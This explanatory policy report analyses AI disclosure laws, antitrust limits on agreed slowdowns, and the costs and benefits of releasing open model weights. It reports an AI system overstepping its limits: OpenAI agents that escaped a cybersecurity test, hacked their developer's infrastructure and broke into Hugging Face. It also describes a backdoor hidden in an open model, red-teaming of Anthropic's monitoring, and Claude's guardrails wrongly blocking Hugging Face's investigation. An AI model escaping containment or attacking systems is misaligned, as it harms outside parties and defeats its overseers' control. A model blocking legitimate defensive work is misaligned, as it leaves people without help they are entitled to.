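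A disclosure rule would also have more trouble covering all the competitors in AI. Prices jumped in Aarhus, where the authority published figures for nearly all the local competitors, but rose much less in Copenhagen, where it left out half the plants. Concrete hardens within hours, so a plant competes only with its neighbours, and new plants seldom open. AI developers compete across borders, so a national rule would leave some of them out. They also release major models only a few times a year, so they have fewer chances to respond to one another than Perth's petrol stations, which set prices every day and still needed twelve years of practice to coordinate.

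Faster imitation and higher research spending were good for most of the industries that the patent law covered. But in a race to build dangerous AI systems, the same 4 per cent rise in spending could make developers go faster, unless it went into safety. Developers that had to publish their methods also would not automatically get an exclusive right in exchange, so the smaller ones might react more like the European firms that had to disclose their accounts.

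Customers who compare AI developers' safety records could support restraint by leaving careless developers, whereas drivers in Chile who compared prices undermined the sellers' coordination.

Ordinary collusion would remain a risk with or without a disclosure law. If Anthropic and OpenAI go public, their executives will speak to investors every quarter. An executive who says that the company will delay its next model if its rivals do the same is using U-Haul's method for a different purpose, and a competition authority may find it hard to tell the two purposes apart if prices also rise. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by excluding prices, customers and contracts from what developers must publish.

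## Evidence from disclosure rules for AI developers

Lawmakers in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have written disclosure rules for developers of advanced AI models. The rules cover safety practices, test results and incidents, and rivals could use that information to enforce restraint on each other if they received it in time. None of the rules requires developers to disclose prices or customer contracts, so they are unlikely to raise prices as Denmark's reports on concrete prices did.

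### What developers must reveal, and to whom

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of "general-purpose" models, meaning those that can do a wide range of tasks, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). Developers must document how they built a model and publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that developers must help companies that build on the model to understand its capabilities and limitations. Developers have further duties for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists these, including adversarial testing and reporting serious incidents.

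The American laws closely resemble one another. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) came first. New York then rewrote its RAISE Act along the same lines in *S. 8828*, and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) added a compulsory audit. All three apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and put most of the duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A smaller developer of such a model must report incidents, but its public report only has to cover basics such as the release date and intended uses.

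| | EU AI Act | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties begin | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit January 2028 |
| Published | Summary of training content | Safety framework; risk summary with each new model | As in California | As in California, plus a redacted audit report |
| Sent to authorities in confidence | Technical documentation on request; serious incidents | Incidents; summaries of risk from internal use, normally every three months | As in California | As in California |
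| Deadline for reporting an incident | Without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

In the safety framework, a developer explains how it tests for catastrophic risks, what it does about them and how it decides whether to release a model. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, through weapons, autonomous crime or a model escaping control.

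None of the four laws requires a developer to publish its code or weights. The state laws require large developers to explain how they protect unreleased weights from theft. Article 53 of the EU Act (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) exempts developers from the documentation duties if they publish a model's weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence. They still have to publish the training summary, and the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. Theoretical models of such exemptions raise the concern that they could cause a leading developer to lose its lead, but a challenger close enough to overtake it would probably also have a systemic-risk model and get no exemption. The state laws have no exemption for open models, so publishing the weights of a covered model requires the same report as selling access to it.

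The closest thing to a duty to reveal code is the European Commission's power to request access to source code when it evaluates a model. Rivals would not see the code.

### Enforcement in late 2026

Enforcement had hardly begun by late 2026. The European Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026, a year after the developers' duties started. California's law was in force, but New York's and Illinois's laws were not. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws a de facto national standard, since developers release the same models everywhere.

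Only state attorneys general can sue under these laws, and the penalties are small. A fine of $1 million is at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York cut its maximum fines from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Developers probably worry more about losing customers or being investigated than about the fine.

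### What rivals would learn, and when

Suppose a developer starts using a new model internally in March and releases it in December. If the developer assesses the model's risks, California should receive a summary by about June. Rivals can read the public report in December, when they can also try the model. In the pacing example, firms facing a hazard of 0.11 had to learn of each other's progress within about six months. Here the regulator would learn of the model within about three months, but rivals would learn of it only after nine.

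The state laws do not require developers to announce large training runs either. The EU Act comes closer, because a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross the systemic-risk threshold. The Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of such models, while protecting trade secrets. If the Commission listed a model before its release, rivals would learn only that it was coming.

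Rivals would learn of incidents even later. California must publish anonymised totals each year from January 2027, New York from 2028 and Illinois from 2029. If a developer reported an incident in California in mid-January 2027, it might first appear officially as an unnamed entry in a summary a year later. The definition of an incident is also narrow. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury, leads to harm on the catastrophic scale, or involves a model deceiving its own developer in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The break-in by OpenAI's agents into another company's systems in the summer of 2026 would probably not have qualified on its own.

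The laws require much faster disclosure of policy changes. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. If it dropped a promise to delay any model that failed a certain test, its rivals would know within a month. It also breaks the law if it fails to follow its own framework or misleads anyone about whether it does. This helps ensure that the published policy is the one in use, as program equilibrium requires.

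Under disclosure rules, a developer can write a framework so vague that it is hard to break, and the rules don't require it to say how fast it will develop AI or when it would stop. Rivals also cannot see violations for themselves. Illinois's auditors could help with this, because they must have no financial interest in the developer, can read unredacted documents and will describe any material deviations they find. But the audits are annual, so a breach just after one could stay hidden for more than twelve months.

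### What developers disclose in practice

The best measure of developers' openness predates most of these rules. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company reveals the computing power it used for training. Seven companies supplied their own reports, and the researchers gathered the information on the other six. The average score was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

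The fall only partly reflects a change in companies' behaviour. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) introduced new indicators, made several others harder to satisfy, and scored some companies for the first time, including two of the least open. But six companies that were scored in both years fell by an average of 15.5 points, so the newcomers do not explain the drop. Meta and Mistral account for 66 of the 93 points those six lost. Some companies also stopped publishing information they had previously disclosed. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

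Companies disclose least about training data, computing power and how people use their models. They usually publish test results for capabilities and risks, but often without enough detail for others to repeat the tests, and only some let outsiders test a model before release. These gaps make restraint harder, because computing power is one of the better clues to how fast a rival is moving, and a risk score is of little use if nobody can check how the developer got it.

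Companies that publish their models' weights varied widely in how much else they disclosed. Among them, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta, all members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a high one. If so, publishing rankings would push the lowest scorers to catch up with their peers but do little to encourage any company to lead.

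Companies that had signed the EU's code of practice scored slightly higher than the rest, mostly because they disclosed more about topics such as usage policies. Companies that were already more open may have been more willing to sign.

### The proposal on internal models

The laws tie public reports to a model's release, so the reports miss the models that developers use on their own research. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, April 2026) proposes that developers disclose how these models score on tests of AI research skill, how long the models work without human direction, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Developers would also give details of safeguards and of which employees have access. They would report test scores after each major update or every 90 days, whichever came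 sooner.

Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that disclosure could help competitors. Figures on computing power could reveal a new training run well before the model's release, and a visible shift of computing power towards internal research could push rivals to speed up their own. Developers might also face public criticism for giving their models too much freedom. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers publish only summaries, sometimes after a delay, and give the sensitive details to regulators or to auditors bound by confidentiality agreements.

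That remedy protects trade secrets, but it also removes the information that would help rivals to hold back. Charnock and colleagues worry that early news of a rival's progress would make firms race, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model it can help them to pace themselves. The proposal includes no data on which is more likely. A developer could show that it had changed course without revealing how its models work by publishing one figure, such as the share of its internal computing that goes to unreleased models. If that share rose from 20 to 40 per cent, rivals would know that the developer's priorities had changed but not the size of the effort.

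### Evaluators inside the companies

In his September 2026 essay calling for a slower pace, Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Such visits can improve safety. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. METR has also read internal documents and questioned staff to review Anthropic's report on sabotage risk.

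Such an evaluator learns a great deal long before release, but rivals don't learn it any sooner unless the evaluator is allowed to tell them. The pledges would encourage more restraint if both companies let their evaluators announce, for example, that a company had broken its framework or begun using a much more capable model internally. The same evaluator could work at both companies and confirm to each that the other was keeping to its policy, much like the trusted third party Bostrom suggested.

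The White House accord does not require companies to inform their rivals either, and signatories that shared audit results privately could face antitrust problems.

### Agreements to slow down

American antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing between rivals, without considering their benefits. For most others, they weigh the harm to competition against the benefits, an approach called the rule of reason. An agreement to delay models might fall into the first group because it resembles a limit on output.

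Safety might not justify an agreed slowdown under the rule of reason either. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding because, the society said, it would lead to cheaply built and dangerous buildings. The Court held that a defendant cannot justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. The society's argument is uncomfortably close to the case for an agreed slowdown, though developers could reply that they would still compete in every way except by skipping safety work.

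Informal government approval gives firms little protection from antitrust law. In a 1940 case about oil companies that had acted together to raise petrol prices, the Supreme Court said that tacit approval from federal officials gave no immunity. A president's signature on a voluntary accord therefore does not protect firms as an act of Congress could. One existing statute, the Defense Production Act, does give firms a defence when they follow a voluntary agreement that the government has sponsored and supervises. The government used this provision for medical supplies in 2020.

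European competition law makes more allowance for public benefits. In 1999 the European Commission exempted an agreement by washing-machine makers to stop selling their least energy-efficient models, because the savings outweighed the loss of choice. The carmakers it later fined, by contrast, had agreed to withhold a cleaner product.

Some forms of cooperation carry much less antitrust risk. Rivals may lobby together for a law that slows all of them, and American courts generally judge common safety standards under the rule of reason, especially when fair procedures stop one company from writing them to disadvantage another. A developer may also slow down on its own after seeing its rivals do so, since acting alike without an agreement is legal. Pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model needs no agreement.

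The strongest legal argument for a disclosure rule is that it doesn't require companies to make an agreement with each other. If they arrange to share their development plans, a court may treat the exchange as evidence of a conspiracy. When a statute makes each company publish its progress, each can still respond as it likes. Existing laws require companies to publish their safety policies but not how fast their development is moving.

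### Measuring an effect

No study has yet measured whether any of these laws, pledges or audits made AI developers more likely to cooperate. Wan and colleagues measure how much companies disclose, but not how rivals respond. Charnock and colleagues base their argument on risks and benefits. The legal texts show only what lawmakers intended.

The usual method would be to compare companies that a rule covers with similar ones that it does not. The staggered dates of the state laws are little help, because a developer that complies in California publishes the same documents for readers in Illinois. The $500 million threshold is more promising, but few companies are near it, and the largest developers are far above it. Researchers could instead use the 30-day rule to check whether, each time a developer loosened or tightened its framework, its rivals moved the same way over the next few months.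 They would have to separate imitation from a common cause, such as a frightening incident that made every company more careful at once.

A regulator could run a better test by choosing at random when to publish summaries of developers' internal progress. For example, five developers could each submit a summary every quarter for two years, 40 in total. The regulator would publish half of them after one month and half after six, and researchers would check whether rivals delay releases or lengthen their safety tests more often after early publication. With so few companies, the test could detect only a large effect, and developers might write less informative summaries once they knew rivals would read them. A cheaper first step would be to repeat the £2 race experiment with the rival's position hidden from half the pairs.

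## Harm to outsiders: misuse, accidents and open weights

An open-weight release affects people outside the industry as well as other developers. Some outsiders benefit from a free model, and others are harmed when someone misuses it. Economists use the term "externality" for a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in a decision. Critics of open weights object that a developer can release a model for sound commercial reasons, and even contribute to work that developers share, while outsiders are harmed.

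### What the developer leaves out

Suppose a release would bring outsiders benefits worth 10, and the developer would bear 5 per cent of any harm through lawsuits, lost customers or attacks on its own systems. The developer compares that 5 per cent with its own gain and ignores both the rest of the harm and the benefits to outsiders.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own gain from opening | 2 | −1 |
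| Benefit to outsiders | 10 | 10 |
| Total harm | 15 | 3 |
| Developer's share of the harm | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Developer's result | 1.25, so it opens | −1.15, so it stays closed |
| Result for everyone | 2 + 10 − 15 = −3 | −1 + 10 − 3 = 6 |

The developer openly releases the model that does net harm and withholds the one that would do net good. The externality argument therefore shows that developers' choices are a poor guide to what is good for everyone, since they can release too little as well as too much.

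Cooperation between developers corrects only one of these mistakes. If rivals released models worth 2 to the developer in return, it would gain 0.85 by opening the second model. A pact to contribute does not correct the mistake with the first model, because the people harmed are not parties to the pact.

### Release cannot be undone

The argument that open weights make misuse worse has three premises: nobody can undo a release, users can remove a model's safeguards, and attackers gain more from open weights than defenders do.

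Hardly anyone disputes that developers cannot control model weights after releasing them. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the risk of misuse from dangerous open models as irreversible. The companies that signed Microsoft's July 2026 letter against restrictions, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, also accept this loss of control.

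Users also benefit from this permanence. OpenAI could stop supplying its models to Cursor, but nobody can take away an open model that Cursor already runs. Because permanence increases both the harm from a mistaken release and the value of a good one, the argument depends on the other two premises.

### What a release adds

Anyone who has a model's weights can remove the safeguards its developer trained into it. A developer can therefore test what the model could do without them, as OpenAI did before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI set out two questions. The first was whether attackers could modify the larger model until it reached the level OpenAI calls "High", which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could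 already do in biology.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated a skilled attacker with a computing budget of over a million dollars. Their modified version of gpt-oss stayed below OpenAI's High capability threshold in both biology and cybersecurity. On OpenAI's own biology tests, it scored one point above the closed model o3 on one test and below it on the others. On most of the tests, at least one other open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss.

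Comparisons like this measure marginal risk, the harm a release makes possible beyond what people could do without it. Wallace and colleagues did not modify the other open models in the same way, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added. But OpenAI was judging its own release, and its own advisory group reviewed the results.

The test is fair to a single developer but can mislead when many developers use it in turn. If each of ten releases makes misusers 5 per cent more capable than they were before it, each looks harmless, but together they make misusers 63 per cent more capable.

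It also lets developers justify a release by pointing to each other's releases. Suppose the first model's harms and benefits build up evenly over its life, and a rival will release an equally capable model a fifth of the way through. The first developer's release then brings forward only 3 of the harm and 2 of the benefit to outsiders. Adding the developer's own gain of 2 gives a total of 1. The rival can reason in the same way about a third developer. Each release passes the test, but outsiders end up 5 worse off than if everyone had held back, although a developer that held back alone would achieve little.

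### Attackers and defenders

Most of the evidence on whether open models help attackers comes from cybersecurity. AISI tested models on 70 short tasks, some within reach of a data analyst and some that usually need a decade of experience, and on attacks against simulated company networks. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, which Zhipu (Z.ai outside China) released in June 2026, matched a closed model from four months earlier on the short tasks and one from almost seven months earlier on the 32-step attack. In 2025, open models had trailed closed ones by 6 to 10 months. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also found GLM-5.2 similar in cyber skill to the closed model from four months earlier.

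These networks had no active defenders, so the results are better evidence of how the models compare than of how much damage they could do. A full-length attack run cost about $85 with the closed models and $46 with GLM-5.2.

AISI warned that its figures could not be used to predict whether open models would soon match Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, two closed models of April 2026 that had made some of the largest advances it had seen. In July the two institutes tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs programs from websites. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, according to CAISI, while the leading American models averaged 76 per cent, according to The Decoder. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, running code of the attacker's choice, whereas the most capable closed models did so on 20 tasks on average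 with their safeguards off.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* takes this as a sign that alarm about open models may exceed the threat. But the same article reports that Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, scored 54 per cent on ExploitBench in the company's own tests that August, more than double GLM-5.2's score. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, conclude that GLM-5.3 can build complete attacks on its own, as Mythos Preview could about five months earlier. They work for Anthropic, whose closed models compete with Zhipu's. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, gives the comparison as 50 successes in 410 attempts for GLM-5.3 against 56 for Mythos Preview.

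Blanco also cites the researcher Nathan Lambert, who observed that by 6 October, more than a month after the weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. This is only weak evidence against the most alarming predictions, since victims rarely learn which model an attacker used and a month is a short time to plan a major attack.

Defenders use the same skills to find flaws before attackers do, so the signatories of the July letter argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Anthropic instead gave Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. This gave a head start only to the organisations Anthropic had chosen. Other defenders had to wait for a public model, GLM-5.3, which attackers got on the same day.

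Biology may favour attackers more. In Anthropic's response to the letter, Dario Amodei argues that capable models might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while a defence takes years to develop and distribute. He wants tests before release to measure this asymmetry.

The best experiment so far found that language models gave novices only modest help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week trial in the summer of 2025, in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus. Participants were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading language models. Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6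 per cent). People with models did better at growing cells, with 69 per cent succeeding against 55 per cent, and got further through most of the intermediate steps. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that a model made success 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So few people finished that the result is consistent with either no help or a doubling of the success rate. The models were closed but ran without safety classifiers, which brings the trial closer to the conditions of an open model. Open models follow closed ones closely enough that people could probably download models this strong by early 2026. The trial is therefore a rough guide to the risk from open models at that time, but a poor guide to the risk from stronger models.

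### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious known accident of 2026 involved closed models. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. According to ChinaTalk, the escape happened during training, and the models hacked OpenAI's own infrastructure before reaching Hugging Face, in events that lasted weeks. OpenAI had not released the models' weights, so restrictions on open models would not have prevented the attack.

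Much of the harm from the test fell on Hugging Face, which had no part in it, so the harm was an externality of closed development. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Hugging Face's staff turned to open models to investigate because Claude's guardrails misclassified their work as an attack and blocked it. OpenAI could switch its agents off once it knew what they were doing, whereas the developer of an open model can't stop copies that run on other people's computers.

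The signatories of the July letter argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, whereas many people can examine an open one. AISI agrees that some safety research needs the weights. But outsiders may miss a great deal even with the weights. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) describes how the security firm ProjectDiscovery hid a back door in one of Alibaba's open models, so that a trigger made it reveal passwords. The firm's researchers thought that almost none of the tools companies use would detect it. Microsoft and Nvidia advise users to check a cryptographic signature, which proves that a file is the one its developer published, but the original may still be unsafe. And if outsiders do find a flaw, attackers who have the old version have no reason to install the fix.

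Another defence of open models is political. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, cited in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), considers preventing the concentration of power the clearest argument for them. The libertarian Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* treats government restriction as the greater danger. In the earlier example, this benefit is part of the 10 that outsiders gain, and the developer earns nothing for providing it.

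Amodei worries about concentrated power too, but mainly power held by authoritarian governments. He thinks the most dangerous model might be one that a state trained in secret for its army and security services, and publishing other models would not stop that. Open models a few months behind the best ones limit what a handful of companies can charge and whom they can refuse to serve, but they offer much less protection against a government that has both a better model and far more computing power.

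### Open models and a pact among the leaders

Four days after the July letter, 1,324 employees of leading AI companies signed another, *Pacing the Frontier* (Willison, 2026). The two letters' aims are hard to combine. If closed developers agreed to release nothing more capable for a year, the pact would stop keeping dangerous capabilities from attackers once open models caught up, but the companies in it would go on losing customers. The pact would therefore protect outsiders for about as long as open models lag behind closed ones, whether that is five months or ten.

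The leaders can foresee this, so some may never join. As in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, a firm gains nothing by slowing down while a rival passes it. *Red Lines* (2026), an analysis of China's advanced AI, counts at least seven Chinese developers with highly capable models and notes that they publish the weights. If each had an independent 80 per cent chance of joining a pact, the chance of all seven joining would be only about 21 per cent.

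A five-month pact could still help by giving defenders time to fix flaws they had found with the leaders' models. It might also give open developers time to catch up with the paused companies, and one that did might stop publishing its models because it would have the same reasons as the leaders to keep them closed.

The leading developers could instead try to restrict open models too, but then it would be hard to tell restraint from collusion. Amodei says that banning American companies from using Chinese open models would protect his industry from competition but do nothing about misuse, since the people who misuse models are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He proposes mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The tests would limit what developers release but not how fast they work, and would hold Zhipu and Anthropic to the same standard.

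### Liability and staged release

A law that made developers pay for more of the harm would directly change their incentives. The developer of the first model releases it openly if it pays for less than 2/15 of the harm, or about 13 per cent, and keeps it closed if it pays for more. Liability would not change the decision on the second model, which the developer already keeps closed. To get that model released, a government would have to pay the developer a little over 1.15 or reward it in some other way.

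Developers can also release a model in stages, first giving access to selected testers or defenders and publishing the weights later, if at all. Only publishing the weights is irreversible. Zhipu took this approach with GLM-5.3 after the model's cyber skills "developed faster than we expected", according to its model card, *GLM-5.3*. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), only selected security partners could use the model at first, in controlled conditions. Zhipu planned to publish the weights about two weeks later.

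A two-week delay may be too short to help much. If 1,000 serious flaws need repair and defenders can fix 100 a week, 800 remain when the weights come out. Suppose a longer delay would reduce the first model's harm from 15 to 8, with a small loss to the developer and to other users. The last three columns show the developer's own result for different shares of the harm.

| | Own gain | Benefit to outsiders | Harm | Result for everyone | 5% share | 10% share | 20% share |
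|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release at once | 2 | 10 | 15 | −3 | 1.25 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Release in stages | 1.5 | 9 | 8 | 2.5 | 1.1 | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| Stay closed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the developer is liable for 5 per cent of the harm, it releases at once. At 10 per cent it releases in stages, which is best for everyone. At 20 per cent it stays closed, and outsiders lose a release that would have done more good than harm. More liability isn't always better, because a developer that pays for all the harm but earns nothing from the benefits will be too cautious.

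Liability also determines whether a developer acts on what it learns during the early stages. A developer that gains 2 from publishing the weights and bears 5 per cent of the harm will publish them whether testers estimate the harm at 3 or at 15. If it bears 20 per cent, it will publish them at an estimate of 3 but not at 15.

All this assumes that a court can connect the harm to the model and that the developer can pay. A victim would have to show which model the attacker used, and the signatories of the July letter concede that modified versions are difficult to trace. A small company can go bankrupt long before paying for a major disaster, so the threat of a lawsuit deters it less than it deters Google. Organisations that run open models would be easier to hold responsible. Microsoft and Nvidia already warn them that they may have to supply controls that a closed developer would provide.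 Such a duty would give a bank good reason to prevent accidents, but it would not deter a criminal who runs the same model.

A single country's liability law would also leave foreign developers free to publish. If American developers held back and others did not, attackers would soon have a comparable model, so the law would mostly change which developer's model they used. Compulsory testing has the same weakness, and Amodei accepts that it would work only if the Chinese government agreed to it. He thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons is possible because China would be at risk from them too.
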